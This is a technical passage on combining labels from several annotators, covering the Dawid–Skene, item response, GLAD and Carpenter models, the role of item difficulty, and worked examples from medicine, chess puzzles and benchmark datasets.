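Differences in difficulty break the assumption that annotators err independently, even if they never meet, because one annotator's mistake is a sign that the item is hard and others may get it wrong too. *Aggregating and Learning from Multiple Annotators* (Paun and Simpson, 2021) illustrates these differences with two pairs of sentences. It is easy to see that a three-day summit in Scotland will last three days. It is harder to judge whether "Turkey to join the EU" follows from a sentence arguing that Turkey needs membership for strategic reasons. The model pools both kinds of pair, and the annotators' errors are correlated across that pool.

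The original medical data probably violate the assumption in another way. The model treats one anaesthetist's three readings of the same form as independent evidence, but a misleading form could mislead the same reader each time. When Pullin and colleagues refitted the model, it left almost no uncertainty about 40 of the 45 patients. Some of that certainty may come from treating related ratings as independent.

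Varying difficulty can undermine the correction of a single annotator's labels as well as the combination of several annotators' labels. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes that correcting one annotator's labels for known error rates requires those rates to be the same across items with the same true label, though it doesn't require independence from the other annotators. If the rates vary with the features of the item, one shared correction may be wrong, even if the average error rates are known exactly.

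### Five annotators with easy and hard items

To see the size of the effect, suppose five annotators label items from two equally common classes. Half the items are easy and half are hard. Each annotator is right on 99% of the easy items and 60% of the hard ones, and within each group the annotators' errors are independent. Each annotator's average accuracy is therefore 79.5%. The next table compares the predictions of a model with that single accuracy to what actually happens.

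| | Predicted from 79.5% accuracy | Actual, all items | Actual, hard items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote is right | 93.8% | 84.1% | 68.3% |
| All five agree | 31.8% | 51.9% | 8.8% |
| A unanimous vote is wrong | 0.1% | 1.0% | 11.6% |

The model understates the error rate of a unanimous vote by a factor of nearly nine overall and about a hundred on hard items. It uses a single accuracy of 79.5% for all items, so by Bayes' rule each label multiplies the odds in favour of its class by 0.795/0.205, or about 3.9, and five matching labels multiply them by about 880. The correct factor per label is 99 on an easy item but only 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, on a hard one, where five matching labels give odds of about 7.6 to 1.

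Unanimous mistakes are rare overall only because most unanimous votes are on easy items. Hard items make up about one in twelve of the unanimous votes but almost all of the unanimous mistakes. Someone who used the model's confidence to choose which labels to check would miss these mistakes.

When nobody knows the true labels, the model also has to estimate the annotators' accuracy, and it gets that wrong too. Two of these annotators give the same label to 75% of items. If they erred independently with an accuracy of 79.5%, they would agree on only 67%. Expectation-maximisation accounts for the extra agreement by raising its estimate of their accuracy. With a very large number of items and a single accuracy to estimate, it converges to about 83.6%. At that accuracy, the model expects majority vote to be right on 96.6% of items, but it is still right on only 84.1%.

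In this example all five annotators are equally good, so the model's label always matches the majority vote, and no method could do better from the votes alone. Treating all items as equally hard therefore doesn't make the labels worse, but it does distort the confidence attached to each label and the estimates of the annotators' accuracy.

### Lost gains and wrong labels

When annotators differ in ability, varying item difficulty can also erase the Dawid–Skene model's advantage over majority vote. Lefort and colleagues simulated 200 items with five classes and ten labels each, drawing the labels from independent confusion matrices as the model assumes. The Dawid–Skene model recovered 89% of the true labels and majority vote 77.5%. They then simulated 500 items, about half of which were so easy that everyone got them right. On the rest, good and bad annotators answered according to their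 matrices. Both methods recovered 81%, while GLAD, a later model that also estimates difficulty, recovered 84.5%. These figures come from single simulated datasets with different mixes of annotators, so difficulty alone does not explain the change between them. Simulations in *STABLEVAL* (2026) also showed that hard items raised the error of all three aggregation methods tested, including Dawid and Skene's.

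The independence assumption can lead to the wrong label when a better use of the same votes would give the right one. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) studies language models that judge answers to yes-or-no questions. These judges may share training data and weaknesses. The paper gives an example with three judges where assuming independence leads to near-certainty in the wrong label, even when each judge's error rates are exactly right.

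They also proved that a method can keep making avoidable errors, however many judges vote, if it ignores a hidden factor that affects all the judges' votes on an item. In this result, the votes are independent only once both the factor and the true label are fixed. Difficulty is one such factor. They did not show that such cases are common, and in the five-annotator example ignoring difficulty does not reduce accuracy. On three real tasks with six judges, though, the researchers' method, which allows for dependence, did better than the classical ones.

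The Dawid–Skene model can also be highly confident about items on which people disagree a great deal. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) fitted it to two collections of safety ratings. The model gave one label, usually "unsafe", a probability above 99% for 92% of the items in the first collection and 98% in the second. Difficulty may not be the main reason. Some of these items probably have no single right answer, but the model assumes that each one does, so it has to treat dissenting raters as mistaken.

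### Diagnostic tests without a gold standard

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they evaluate medical tests. To directly measure a test's *sensitivity* (the share of ill people it identifies) and *specificity* (the share of healthy people it clears), they need a *gold standard*, a reliable way to tell who is ill. Without one, they can give several imperfect tests to the same people and fit a latent class model, which treats each person's true disease status as unknown. The standard model of this type is the two-class Dawid–Skene model, with tests in place of annotators.

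Diagnostic tests often fail on the same patients. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* explains that two tests may measure the same substance in the blood, or that every test may detect severe disease better than mild disease. In the second case, a patient with mild disease is like a hard item.

Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, showed that a wrong assumption about how test errors are related can bias the estimates of sensitivity, specificity and disease frequency. Their large-sample results showed that the problem is general and that collecting more patients does not remove it. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) works through the simplest case, with three tests, where exact formulas turn the associations between test results into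 estimates of accuracy and disease frequency. If the tests also agree for reasons other than the disease, these estimators "clearly have no basis".

A model can allow for dependence, but Albert and Dodd found that with only a few tests, the data may not show which form of dependence is right. *Latent Class Analysis*, a review of diagnostic studies of the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, reports that two common forms are typically very hard to distinguish with ten tests or fewer, and that even ten is usually unrealistic. In the five-annotator example, votes are unanimous on 52% of items instead of the 32% expected from the annotators' true average accuracy. Someone who knew that accuracy could tell that something was wrong, but the votes alone would not show whether the extra agreement came from easy items or from annotators copying one another.

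In *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026) describe the common models that allow for dependence as difficult to implement. They tested an alternative that adds a term for each pair of tests whose errors are related.

Knowing the true answers for a few items may help more than using a better model. In a follow-up study summarised by the US National Institutes of Health, Albert and Dodd considered what happens when some patients also receive the gold-standard test. Giving it to even a small percentage of patients made the accuracy estimates insensitive to the assumed form of dependence. Labelling projects can do something similar by having experts settle the true labels of a sample, as long as the experts are right. Experts are most likely to be wrong on the hardest items, as the specialists' errors on GPQA show.

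## Item response curves and what they say about the hardest items

Unlike the Dawid–Skene model, item response models give each item its own difficulty. In a school test with an answer key, the only unknowns are the test-takers' abilities and the items' properties.

The simplest version is the *Rasch model*, or one-parameter model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

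Here exp(x) is e, about 2.72, raised to the power x. A person whose ability equals the item's difficulty is right half the time. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e, and each extra unit of difficulty divides them by e. Someone whose ability is two units above the item's difficulty is right 88% of the time, and someone two units below it is right 12% of the time.

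### Discrimination, guessing and slips

The Rasch model assumes that ability matters equally on every item. The two-parameter model drops this assumption by multiplying the gap between ability and difficulty by the item's *discrimination*, a. If discrimination is high, a small increase in ability around the item's difficulty takes a person from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding. If it is low, strong and weak test takers do about equally well.

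The three-parameter model adds the *guessing floor*, c. One way to read it is that a person either works out the answer, with the probability given by the two-parameter model, or guesses and is right with probability c. For a question with four equally tempting options, c would be 25%. The four-parameter model also has an upper limit, d, because people sometimes slip even on items that are easy for them. Its formula includes the other three as special cases:

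P(correct) = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

Setting d = 1 gives the three-parameter model. Setting c = 0 as well gives the two-parameter model, and also setting a = 1 gives the Rasch model. The next table shows the chance of a correct answer under each model, with a discrimination of 1 in the last two columns.

| Ability minus difficulty | Rasch model | Two-parameter, discrimination 2 | Three-parameter, floor 25% | Four-parameter, floor 25%, upper limit 95% |
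|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.8% | 0.03% | 26.3% | 26.3% |
| −2 | 11.9% | 1.8% | 33.9% | 33.3% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 62.5% | 60% |
| +2 | 88.1% | 98.2% | 91.1% | 86.7% |
| +4 | 98.2% | 99.97% | 98.7% | 93.7% |

With a guessing floor, an item's difficulty is the ability at which the chance of success is halfway between the floor and the upper limit, rather than 50%. In the three-parameter column, that halfway point is 62.5%.

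The upper limit makes little difference in some school tests. Barton and Lord (1981), in *An Upper Asymptote for the Three-Parameter Logistic Item-Response Model*, compared the three-parameter model with and without the limit on four data sets. Adding the limit improved the fit in only two and generally left the students' estimated abilities unchanged. The limit could matter more for labelling, because annotators who earn a few cents per batch may make careless mistakes more often than students in an exam.

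The upper limit can also help find mistakes in an answer key. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, collected the answers of 114 AI models to 20,986 multiple-choice items. The ablest models should tend to match a correct key even on a hard item, but should be the least likely to match a wrong one. For each item, Land and Bikel therefore compared a curve with an upper limit of 1 to one with an upper limit of 0. A language model that combined the verdicts of several strong models judged the key to be wrong for 95% of the 200 items with the strongest evidence for a limit of 0. A low upper limit does not prove that the key is wrong, because an item that is ambiguous or too hard for even the best models can produce the same pattern.

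### Estimating ability and difficulty from marked answers

In the Rasch model, researchers can compare the difficulty of two questions without knowing anyone's ability. Suppose that 100 people each get exactly one of two questions right, and that 80 of them get question A right and 20 get question B right. For any one person, the odds of getting only A right rather than only B are

exp(difficulty of B − difficulty of A)

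Ability cancels out, so it doesn't matter whether the 100 people are good or bad students. The observed odds are 4 to 1, so B is harder by the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.4 units. Ability doesn't cancel out if the two questions differ in discrimination or if people can guess.

The usual method for the larger models, as Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, is marginal maximum likelihood with expectation-maximisation, the algorithm that Dawid and Skene used. Here the hidden quantity is each person's ability instead of each item's true label. In outline, the method works as follows:

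1. Assume that abilities in the population follow a bell curve, and start with rough values for the items, such as a high difficulty for those that few people got right.
2. For each person, calculate how probable each level of ability is, given their right and wrong answers.
3. Refit each item's curve to the share of correct answers at each level of ability, dividing each person among the levels according to those probabilities.
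4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values settle, and then use the finished curves to estimate each person's ability.

Ability and difficulty share one scale because the formula uses only the gap between them. The answers don't determine where zero lies on that scale, since adding 100 to every ability and difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged. In models with discrimination, the unit is also arbitrary, because doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every discrimination leaves the probabilities the same. Researchers therefore fix the scale by convention. Land and Bikel, for example, set the average ability to about 0 and the standard deviation to about 1. An ability of 0 then means average for the group, and the same person would get a lower number in a stronger group.

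The guessing floor is often hard to estimate because the evidence comes from people who find the item far too difficult, and a test may include few of them. The manual page *ASYMPTOTE= item upper and lower asymptotes = No*, for the Rasch software Winsteps, notes that many analysts fill in a value instead of estimating one. Land and Bikel did this in the first stage of their fit, setting the floor to one half or one quarter depending on the number of options.

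A wrong floor also distorts the estimated difficulty. Suppose people of ability 0 get an item right 62.5% of the time. With a discrimination of 1, the item's difficulty is 0 if the floor is 25%, but −0.5 if there is no floor. *Some Standard Errors in Item Response Theory* (Wainer, 1981) showed that estimating the floor from the data can make the difficulty estimate much less accurate. *Some Supporting Evidence for Lord's Guideline for Estimating "c"* (Thissen and Wainer, 1985) warns that errors in the two estimates are closely linked. So even with a perfect answer key, the part of the curve that describes the hardest items may mostly reflect the analyst's assumption.

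### Chess puzzles

Chess websites apply these ideas on a very large scale. In a chess puzzle, the player has to find the winning moves from a given position. On Lichess, every attempt counts as a game between the player and the puzzle, according to Lichess' *New Puzzles are here!* A player who finds the solution gains rating points and the puzzle loses them. If the player fails, the puzzle gains points. The player's rating measures ability and the puzzle's rating measures difficulty, both on the same scale.

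Lichess uses a rating system called Glicko-2, which extends the older Elo system by keeping track of how uncertain each rating is. Pelanek (2016), in *Applications of the Elo Rating System in Adaptive Educational Systems*, points out that Elo and the Rasch model predict results with the same curve. Only the units differ:

P(solved) = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−(player's rating − puzzle's rating)/400</sup>)

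The 10 and the 400 are historical conventions, and they make one Rasch unit equal to about 174 rating points. By this formula, a player rated 1500 solves half of the puzzles rated 1500, 24% of those rated 1700, about 5% of those rated 2000, and 0.3% of those rated 2500. These predictions assume that the ratings are accurate.

The Elo system estimates ratings one result at a time. After each attempt, it changes the player's rating by

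K × (result − predicted chance of success)

where the result is 1 for a solved puzzle and 0 for a failure, and K sets the size of the steps. If K is 20, the player rated 1500 gains about 19 points for solving a puzzle rated 2000 and loses about 1 point for failing. The puzzle's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. When the player really does solve 5.3% of such puzzles, the gains and losses cancel out on average and the rating stays roughly where it is. A player who does better than predicted will rise. Unlike the usual item response methods, which assume that ability stays constant during a test, this rule can follow people as they improve.

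The ratings of the hardest puzzles take the longest to become reliable. Björkqvist's *Estimating the Difficulty of Chess Puzzles* used about 4.55 million Lichess puzzles, many of which had ratings near the starting value of 1500. Puzzles that are truly very hard or very easy need many attempts before their ratings move far enough from that value.

Puzzle ratings also depend on how the puzzles are presented and who attempts them. Lichess awards fewer points for a puzzle when it shows the theme beforehand, such as an attack on two pieces at once, because the theme is a hint. The blogger saychess noticed in *Are Chess Improvers Causing a Lichess Tactic Rating Deflation?* that puzzle ratings seemed lower than in data downloaded in December 2021. The positions had not become easier, so if the drop is real, it comes from changes in the players or in how they solve puzzles.

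### The chance of a correct label as difficulty grows without limit

A chess position usually offers a few dozen legal moves, and a long puzzle needs several correct moves in a row. Guessing therefore rarely works, so the curve can reasonably fall almost to zero. Many labelling tasks have only two possible answers, and the models make very different predictions about the hardest items in these tasks.

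For a person of any given ability, the chance of a correct label falls to 0 in the Rasch and two-parameter models as difficulty grows without limit. In the three- and four-parameter models it falls to the guessing floor. GLAD, which Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues introduced in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, is a model for items with two classes, and in it the chance falls to one half. Its formula multiplies ability by a positive number β instead of subtracting difficulty from ability:

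P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−ability × β)), with difficulty = 1/β

As an item gets harder, β approaches 0 and even the best annotator's chance of being right approaches 50%. An ability of 0 has a fixed meaning in this model, which is that the annotator's labels carry no information. An annotator with negative ability tends to give the opposite of the true label.

These differences do not always show on easier items. Suppose an annotator gets 90% of two-class items right at one level of difficulty and 70% at the next. All three kinds of curve can match both figures exactly but give different accuracies on harder items.

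| Level of difficulty | Rasch model | Three-parameter model, floor 50% | GLAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| One step harder | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Two steps harder | 38% | 55% | 58% |
| Three steps harder | 14% | 51% | 53% |
| Without limit | 0% | 50% | 50% |

Each step adds the same amount to the difficulty in the Rasch and three-parameter columns, and divides β by the same factor in the GLAD column. Testing the annotator only at the two easier levels would not show which column was right. But on the hardest items, a large panel of such annotators would usually choose the wrong label if the Rasch column were right, and would tend towards the right label if either of the others were. This difference also affects a model trained on the labels.

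In the Rasch model, the probability of a correct answer approaches zero as items get harder. For an open question, this can happen without anyone being misled. Few people could unscramble "elmtweoascnednkg", and a random attempt is almost certain to be wrong because there are countless wrong answers. On a two-class item, blind guessing would be right half the time, so using the Rasch model means assuming that every sufficiently hard item misleads people into choosing the wrong class. That may be roughly right for questions on which a persuasive adviser is mistaken, as in Recchia and colleagues' experiment, but it is wrong for a photograph too blurred to show anything, where people can only guess.

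**Accuracy levels off at the guessing floor** on the hardest items if people guess when they cannot work out the answer. This fits multiple-choice questions whose options all look equally plausible to someone who doesn't know the subject. Non-experts scored 34% on GPQA's four-option questions. If they guessed at random whenever they were stuck, they worked out about 12% of the answers.

Real guessing is often less random than this. Test writers try to make the wrong options attractive, so people with little knowledge can do worse than chance, which is why Land and Bikel let the floor fall below chance. On a two-class item with a floor of 10%, people of low ability would nearly always be misled. The three-parameter model can therefore describe misleading items as well as guessing, as long as the analyst does not fix the floor at 50% in advance.

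GLAD's limit of 50% accuracy fits items that contain too little information, such as the blurred photograph. The three-parameter model with a floor of 50% has the same limit, but the two models differ in how much ability helps on a hard item. In the three-parameter model, every item has a level of ability at which annotators are right 75% of the time, and those well above that level are nearly always right. A hard item therefore separates the best annotators from the rest. In GLAD, greater difficulty flattens the whole curve. If β is 0.1, an annotator with an ability of 1 is right 52% of the time and one with an ability of 4 only 60%. Wullschleger and colleagues point out that GLAD's difficulty therefore acts on the slope of the curve, which standard item response models treat as discrimination.

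GLAD also cannot represent an item that misleads competent people, because under the model anyone with positive ability has a better than even chance of labelling any given item correctly. Only annotators with negative ability do worse than chance, and they do worst on easy items. With an ability of −1, the chance of a correct label is 12% on an easy item (β = 2) and 47.5% on a hard one (β = 0.1). Someone misled only by hard items would do worst on those instead.

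Some misleading items don't fit any of these curves, which never fall as ability increases if discrimination is positive. Ludewig et al. (2023), in *The features of plausible but incorrect options*, discuss a vocabulary question that asks for the best synonym of "king" and offers both "monarch" and "crown". "Monarch" is the better answer, but "crown" can stand for the king in a phrase such as "property of the crown". A student who knows neither word can only guess. One who has met the phrase has a reason to choose "crown", and one with a better grasp of both words will choose "monarch". If enough students know the phrase but lack that better grasp, accuracy will fall and then rise as ability increases.

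A batch of items can contain blurred images, questions people guess on, and questions that mislead them, so no single limit would be right for every item.

### Items that are hard for some people and easy for others

All these models also assume that a single number can describe a person's ability and that an item is equally hard for everyone. Suppose half the questions on a test are about chemistry and half are about law, all with a difficulty of 0. A chemist has an ability of 2 in chemistry and −2 in law, and a lawyer has the reverse. By the Rasch formula, each is right 88% of the time in their own field and 12% in the other, or 50% overall. A model with one ability per person would rate them as equally able and predict that each has a 50% chance of being right on every question.

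The difficulties would also depend on who took the test. If there were three lawyers for every chemist, people would get 31% of the chemistry answers right and 69% of the law answers, so the chemistry questions would appear much harder. If there were more chemists than lawyers, the law questions would appear harder.

One solution is to estimate several abilities for each person. In the version of Elo that Pelanek describes, a correct answer about fractions raises a student's rating for fractions and, by a smaller amount, the ratings for related skills such as polynomials. *Modeling annotator expertise* (Yan, Rosales and colleagues, 2010) applies a similar idea to labelling, with a model in which an annotator's expertise varies with the data. The drawback is having more numbers to estimate from the same answers.

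The effect can be modest. Land and Bikel estimated separate abilities for different groups of items while holding the items' curves fixed. The six reward models in their panel, which score chatbot answers during training, did somewhat better than their own average at judging which answer people would prefer and somewhat worse at factual multiple-choice questions. These differences were typically about 0.2 to 0.5 of the standard deviation in ability across models.

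People from different groups may differ in their chance of answering a particular item correctly, even when they have the same overall ability. Test designers call this *differential item functioning*. For example, a mathematics problem told as a long story may be harder for someone reading in a second language than for a native speaker who is equally good at mathematics.

The differences can be larger between people and machines. *Item Response Theory for NLP* (Lalor, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) gives examples from a 2019 study that ranked sentence pairs from easiest to hardest, separately for people and for two neural networks. For one pair, the question was whether a girl unwrapping an item is going to find out what is under the paper. This pair ranked 55th for people, but 172nd and 176th for the networks. For another, the question was whether "A cat sleeps on floor" contradicts "Two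 dogs playing in snow". It ranked 168th for people but was among the five easiest for both networks, perhaps because people were unsure whether the sentences had to describe the same scene.

The chess puzzles that newer language models fail to solve are more often the ones that people find hard. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) compared Lichess ratings with the share of puzzles that language models solved. The share fell steadily as the ratings rose, but less steeply than the Elo formula predicts for a human player. Under that formula, an extra 200 rating points should reduce the odds of success to 32% of their previous value. For the language models, the odds fell only to 72% on puzzles of one or two moves and to 45% on puzzles of three to five moves. Part of this difference may come from averaging over models of different strengths, which flattens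 the curve. Even so, ratings based on human players are better for predicting which puzzles will be harder for a language model than for predicting how much harder they will be.

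## Estimating difficulty when nobody knows the right answers

Labelling projects usually have no answer key, so a model has to estimate the true labels together with the annotators' abilities and the items' difficulties. Whitehill and colleagues believed that GLAD (Generative model of Labels, Abilities, and Difficulties) was the first model to estimate all three efficiently from the annotators' labels alone.

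### GLAD's two alternating steps

GLAD's formula is easiest to use when written as odds. For each annotator and item,

P(correct) / P(wrong) = exp(ability × β)

where β is large for easy items and close to 0 for hard ones. Whitehill and colleagues fit the model with expectation-maximisation, as Dawid and Skene did, and repeat two steps until the estimates settle:

1. Hold the abilities and the β values fixed, and use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each possible true label for every item.
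2. Hold those probabilities fixed, and change the abilities and β values so that the observed labels become more probable.

In the Dawid–Skene model, the second step is simple counting. In GLAD, it requires a numerical search, because each annotator's ability is multiplied by the β of every item they labelled, so they can't be worked out separately.

Suppose three annotators look at a photograph of a smile. Psychologists distinguish a Duchenne smile, in which the muscle around the eyes contracts and which they associate with enjoyment, from a merely social one. One annotator, with an ability of 2, answers "Duchenne". The other two each have an ability of 0.5 and answer "social". If β is 1, the able annotator has an 88% chance of being right on this item and the others a 62% chance. The probability of getting these three labels is

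- 0.881 × 0.378 × 0.378 = 0.126 if the smile is Duchenne
- 0.119 × 0.622 × 0.622 = 0.046 if it is social

If the two kinds of smile are equally common, the probability that this one is Duchenne is 0.126 / (0.126 + 0.046), or 73%. GLAD therefore gives the label chosen by the one able annotator a higher probability than the label chosen by the other two.

A quicker way to get the same result is to calculate the logarithm of the odds in favour of "Duchenne", which is β × (2 − 0.5 − 0.5) = β. For an easy item with a β of 3, the probability would be 95%, and for a hard one with a β of 0.2 it would be 55%. So when the classes are equally common, an item's difficulty directly affects only how probable GLAD makes the favoured label. It can change which label is favoured only indirectly, through the estimates of ability.

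In the second step, the algorithm compares these results with its predictions. The able annotator now has a 73% chance of having been right, below the predicted 88%, and the other two have a 27% chance, below the predicted 62%. All three seem to have done worse than expected, so the algorithm lowers β and the item counts as harder. If all three had answered "Duchenne", the probability of that label would have been 95%, above all three predictions, so β would have risen. Agreement therefore makes an item look easier, even when the annotators agree on the wrong label.

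Most items have only a few labels, so the estimates also depend on the model's prior assumptions. Whitehill and colleagues assume that annotators' abilities follow a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, so they expect about 84% of annotators to do better than guessing.

### Tests of GLAD

Whitehill and colleagues tested whether modelling difficulty helps by simulating 50 annotators labelling 1,000 images, half easy and half hard. Everyone labelled the easy images correctly. On the hard ones, good annotators were right 95% of the time and bad annotators 54%. GLAD mislabelled 4.5% of the images, compared with 8.4% for the Dawid–Skene model and 11.2% for majority vote.

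The paper gives the ratio of good to bad annotators as 25 to 1, but the results make sense only if the ratio is reversed. Two bad annotators would almost never outvote 48 good ones. With two good annotators and 48 bad ones, majority vote would be wrong on 10% to 13% of the images, depending on how ties are handled, which fits the reported figure.

The simulation shows how easy images can make bad annotators look much better than they are when a model ignores difficulty. Over all the images, a good annotator is right 97.5% of the time and a bad one 77%. By Bayes' rule, a label's weight is the logarithm of the odds that it is correct, so a Dawid–Skene model with these error rates would give one good annotator the weight of about three bad ones. On the hard images, where the labels conflict, one good annotator should have the weight of about 18 bad ones. GLAD can give success on the easy images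 little weight when it estimates ability.

The simulated crowd is extreme. Even the bad annotators are right more than half the time on the hard images, and none of the images misleads people.

Whitehill and colleagues tested GLAD on 3,572 labels that 20 online workers gave to 160 photographs of smiles. GLAD agreed with two certified experts in coding facial expressions on 78.1% of the photographs, and majority vote agreed on 71.9%, a difference of ten photographs. Labelling every smile "social" (non-Duchenne) would have scored 64%. The comparison did not include the Dawid–Skene model, so we cannot tell how much of the gain came from modelling difficulty and how much from giving better workers more weight. Duchenne smiles are hard even for certified experts to recognise, so some of GLAD's apparent errors may be the experts' mistakes.

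Another test avoided this problem by using computer-generated creatures called Greebles, whose "sex" depends on whether their horns point up or down, so the right answers were certain. GLAD was more accurate than majority vote for every number of labels per picture from two to eight.

GLAD also performed well when Whitehill and colleagues added artificial annotators who tended to give the opposite of the true label. It assigned these annotators negative abilities and reversed their labels, while majority vote became much less accurate. A model can detect such annotators because they keep disagreeing with everyone else.

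### Combining difficulty with confusion matrices

GLAD gives each annotator a single ability, so it cannot describe a dentist who often misses decay but rarely reports decay in a healthy tooth. Formally, GLAD's sensitivity equals its specificity on any given item (Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues, 2026, *A Model for Imbalanced Label Aggregation*). The Dawid–Skene model allows different error rates for each class but does not account for item difficulty.

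Bob Carpenter, a co-author of several of the papers discussed here, proposed a model in 2008 that does both. As Paun and Simpson explain, it gives each annotator one ability for positive items and another for negative ones, and subtracts the item's difficulty from whichever applies:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability for the item's true class − difficulty)))

If every difficulty is 0, this model is the two-class Dawid–Skene model in different notation. Suppose a dentist finds 80% of decay and clears 95% of healthy teeth on X-rays with a difficulty of 0. On X-rays one unit harder, the model predicts the same dentist will find 60% of decay and clear 87% of healthy teeth.

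Paun and colleagues included a version of this model in their comparison of six annotation models. They also tested a model in which items differ but all annotators are the same. The results below are for 800 pairs of sentences, with ten labels per pair.

| Model | Annotators differ | Items differ in difficulty | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | No | No | 90% |
| Items only | No | Yes | 89% |
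| Dawid–Skene | Yes | No | 92% |
| Hierarchical Dawid–Skene | Yes | No | 93% |
| Carpenter's model | Yes | Yes | 93% |

The hierarchical version of the Dawid–Skene model assumes that annotators come from a common population, and pulls the estimates for annotators who gave few labels towards the average. It did as well as Carpenter's model without using difficulty. When Paun and colleagues used the models to predict held-out labels, the hierarchical model did slightly better on these sentence pairs, Carpenter's did slightly better on a small collection of word meanings, and the two were practically equal on a third collection.

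Estimating difficulty also requires more data. Paun and colleagues could not fit either of the models with item difficulties to the labels from the game Phrase Detectives, because the labels were too sparse, at about seven per item.

Singer and colleagues found a similar pattern on 16 two-class collections. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes. Majority vote scored 80.9%, GLAD 81.2% and the Dawid–Skene model 84.4%. Their own model, CC-Rasch, which has separate abilities and difficulties for each class, scored 84.7%. Allowing for each annotator's error rates on each class therefore helped considerably in choosing the right label, while adding difficulty helped very little.

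CC-Rasch made a larger difference to the rarer class. It found 86% of those items on average, against 81% for Dawid–Skene and 73% for majority vote. Some of this gain came with more false alarms. On a collection of product labels, CC-Rasch found 83% of the rare class and Dawid–Skene only 64%. But CC-Rasch's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.71, against 0.84 for Dawid–Skene. More false alarms may be acceptable in safety inspections, where missing a defect can be worse than checking an item again.

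### Do the models reproduce the votes?

A model can choose good labels even if it describes poorly how people label. In *Hierarchical Bayesian Crowdsourcing with Item Difficulty*, Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024) directly tested how well models describe the way people label. Their full model adds a discrimination parameter and a guessing floor for each item to Carpenter's earlier model. They also fitted many simpler versions of it, including the Dawid–Skene model.

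For each version, they used the fitted model to simulate new labels and compared these with the real ones. One check counted the positive labels from each annotator, and another counted those on each item. Each check gives a value between 0 and 1. A value near 0.5 means the real data look like typical simulated data, and a value near 0 or 1 means the model doesn't reproduce those counts well.

For dental X-rays labelled by five dentists, the Dawid–Skene model predicted too many divided votes and too few lopsided ones. This is expected if the X-rays differ in difficulty, because the model treats them all alike. Models that combined difficulty with separate sensitivity and specificity matched the votes much more closely.

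The text of one version of the paper describes three of the models as adequate, but in its table only one scores above 0.05, a common threshold, on both checks. That model includes difficulty but not discrimination or a guessing floor, so the data support adding difficulty more clearly than adding the other two. Five labels per X-ray are also very few for estimating three separate properties of each one.

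The models did less well on the sentence pairs, and none reproduced the number of positive votes per item well. Online workers had labelled these pairs. Many of the workers were careless, and most had labelled far fewer items than the dentists had.

Han and colleagues also measured how well each model predicted a label not used to fit it. The two versions of their paper report different results for the sentence pairs. In the version with the table, the Dawid–Skene model scores −5084, and models that add difficulty to it score worse, between −5097 and −5123. In the other version, the best of the main models combines difficulty, discrimination, and separate sensitivity and specificity. It is therefore uncertain whether including difficulty improves prediction on this dataset.

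The model with the best score in the table, −4738, treats all annotators as identical and gives each item a single number. In Paun and colleagues' comparison, a similar model agreed with the experts less often than majority vote did and was the worst at predicting held-out labels. The two studies used different versions of the model and held labels back in different ways, so their predictive scores are hard to reconcile. A model that predicts labels well may still miss the true ones, because when most people make the same mistake on an item, the best prediction is that the next person will make it too.

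### Labels, abilities and difficulties on six datasets

The most direct test of whether these models can recover difficulty comes from Wullschleger and colleagues. They fitted one-, two- and three-parameter item response models to six datasets without showing the models the true labels. They also built a version with confusion matrices. In this version, the item response curve gives the chance of a correct label, with an adjustment for how well the annotator recognises each class. If the label is wrong, a table for that annotator gives the chance of each possible mistake:

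P(label l when the true label is k) = (1 − P(correct)) × E(k, l)

The table E lets the model learn that people confuse a tiger shark with a great white more often than with a hummingbird. E is the same for every item, so the model can make mistakes more likely on a hard photograph of a tiger shark, but it cannot change how likely each wrong answer is relative to the others.

Wullschleger and colleagues compared the estimated labels with labels confirmed by experts. The next table gives the F1 scores, with the best of the six item response models in the last column.

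| Dataset | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | GLAD | Best item response model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookalike animals | 0.8115 | 0.8429 | 0.8236 | 0.8458 |
| Music genres | 0.6935 | 0.7714 | 0.7875 | 0.7956 |
| Film reviews | 0.8891 | 0.9151 | 0.9175 | 0.9184 |
| Sentence pairs | 0.9167 | 0.9291 | 0.9264 | 0.9305 |
| CIFAR-10H, about 51 labels per image | 0.9925 | 0.9929 | 0.9924 | 0.9928 |
| CIFAR-10N, three labels per image | 0.9116 | 0.9079 | 0.9117 | 0.9151 |

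An item response model had the highest score on four of the six datasets. Its lead over the best other method was only about 0.001 to 0.003, and the last column has an advantage because it shows the best of six models, chosen after the results were known. MACE, which assumes annotators either know the answer or respond without regard to the item, scored highest on music genres. The item response models' main strength was consistency, since the versions with confusion matrices did well on nearly every dataset.

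Modelling difficulty improved the models' confidence more than their labels. Wullschleger and colleagues measured confidence with the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the truth, where lower is better. On CIFAR-10N, GLAD's labels were hardly better than the majority vote's, but its Brier score was 0.131, compared with 0.171 for Dawid–Skene. The two-parameter model with confusion matrices had a clearly better Brier score than Dawid–Skene on four datasets and about the same score on the other two. This fits the earlier example of five equally good annotators, in which ignoring difficulty left the labels unchanged but made the model far too confident.

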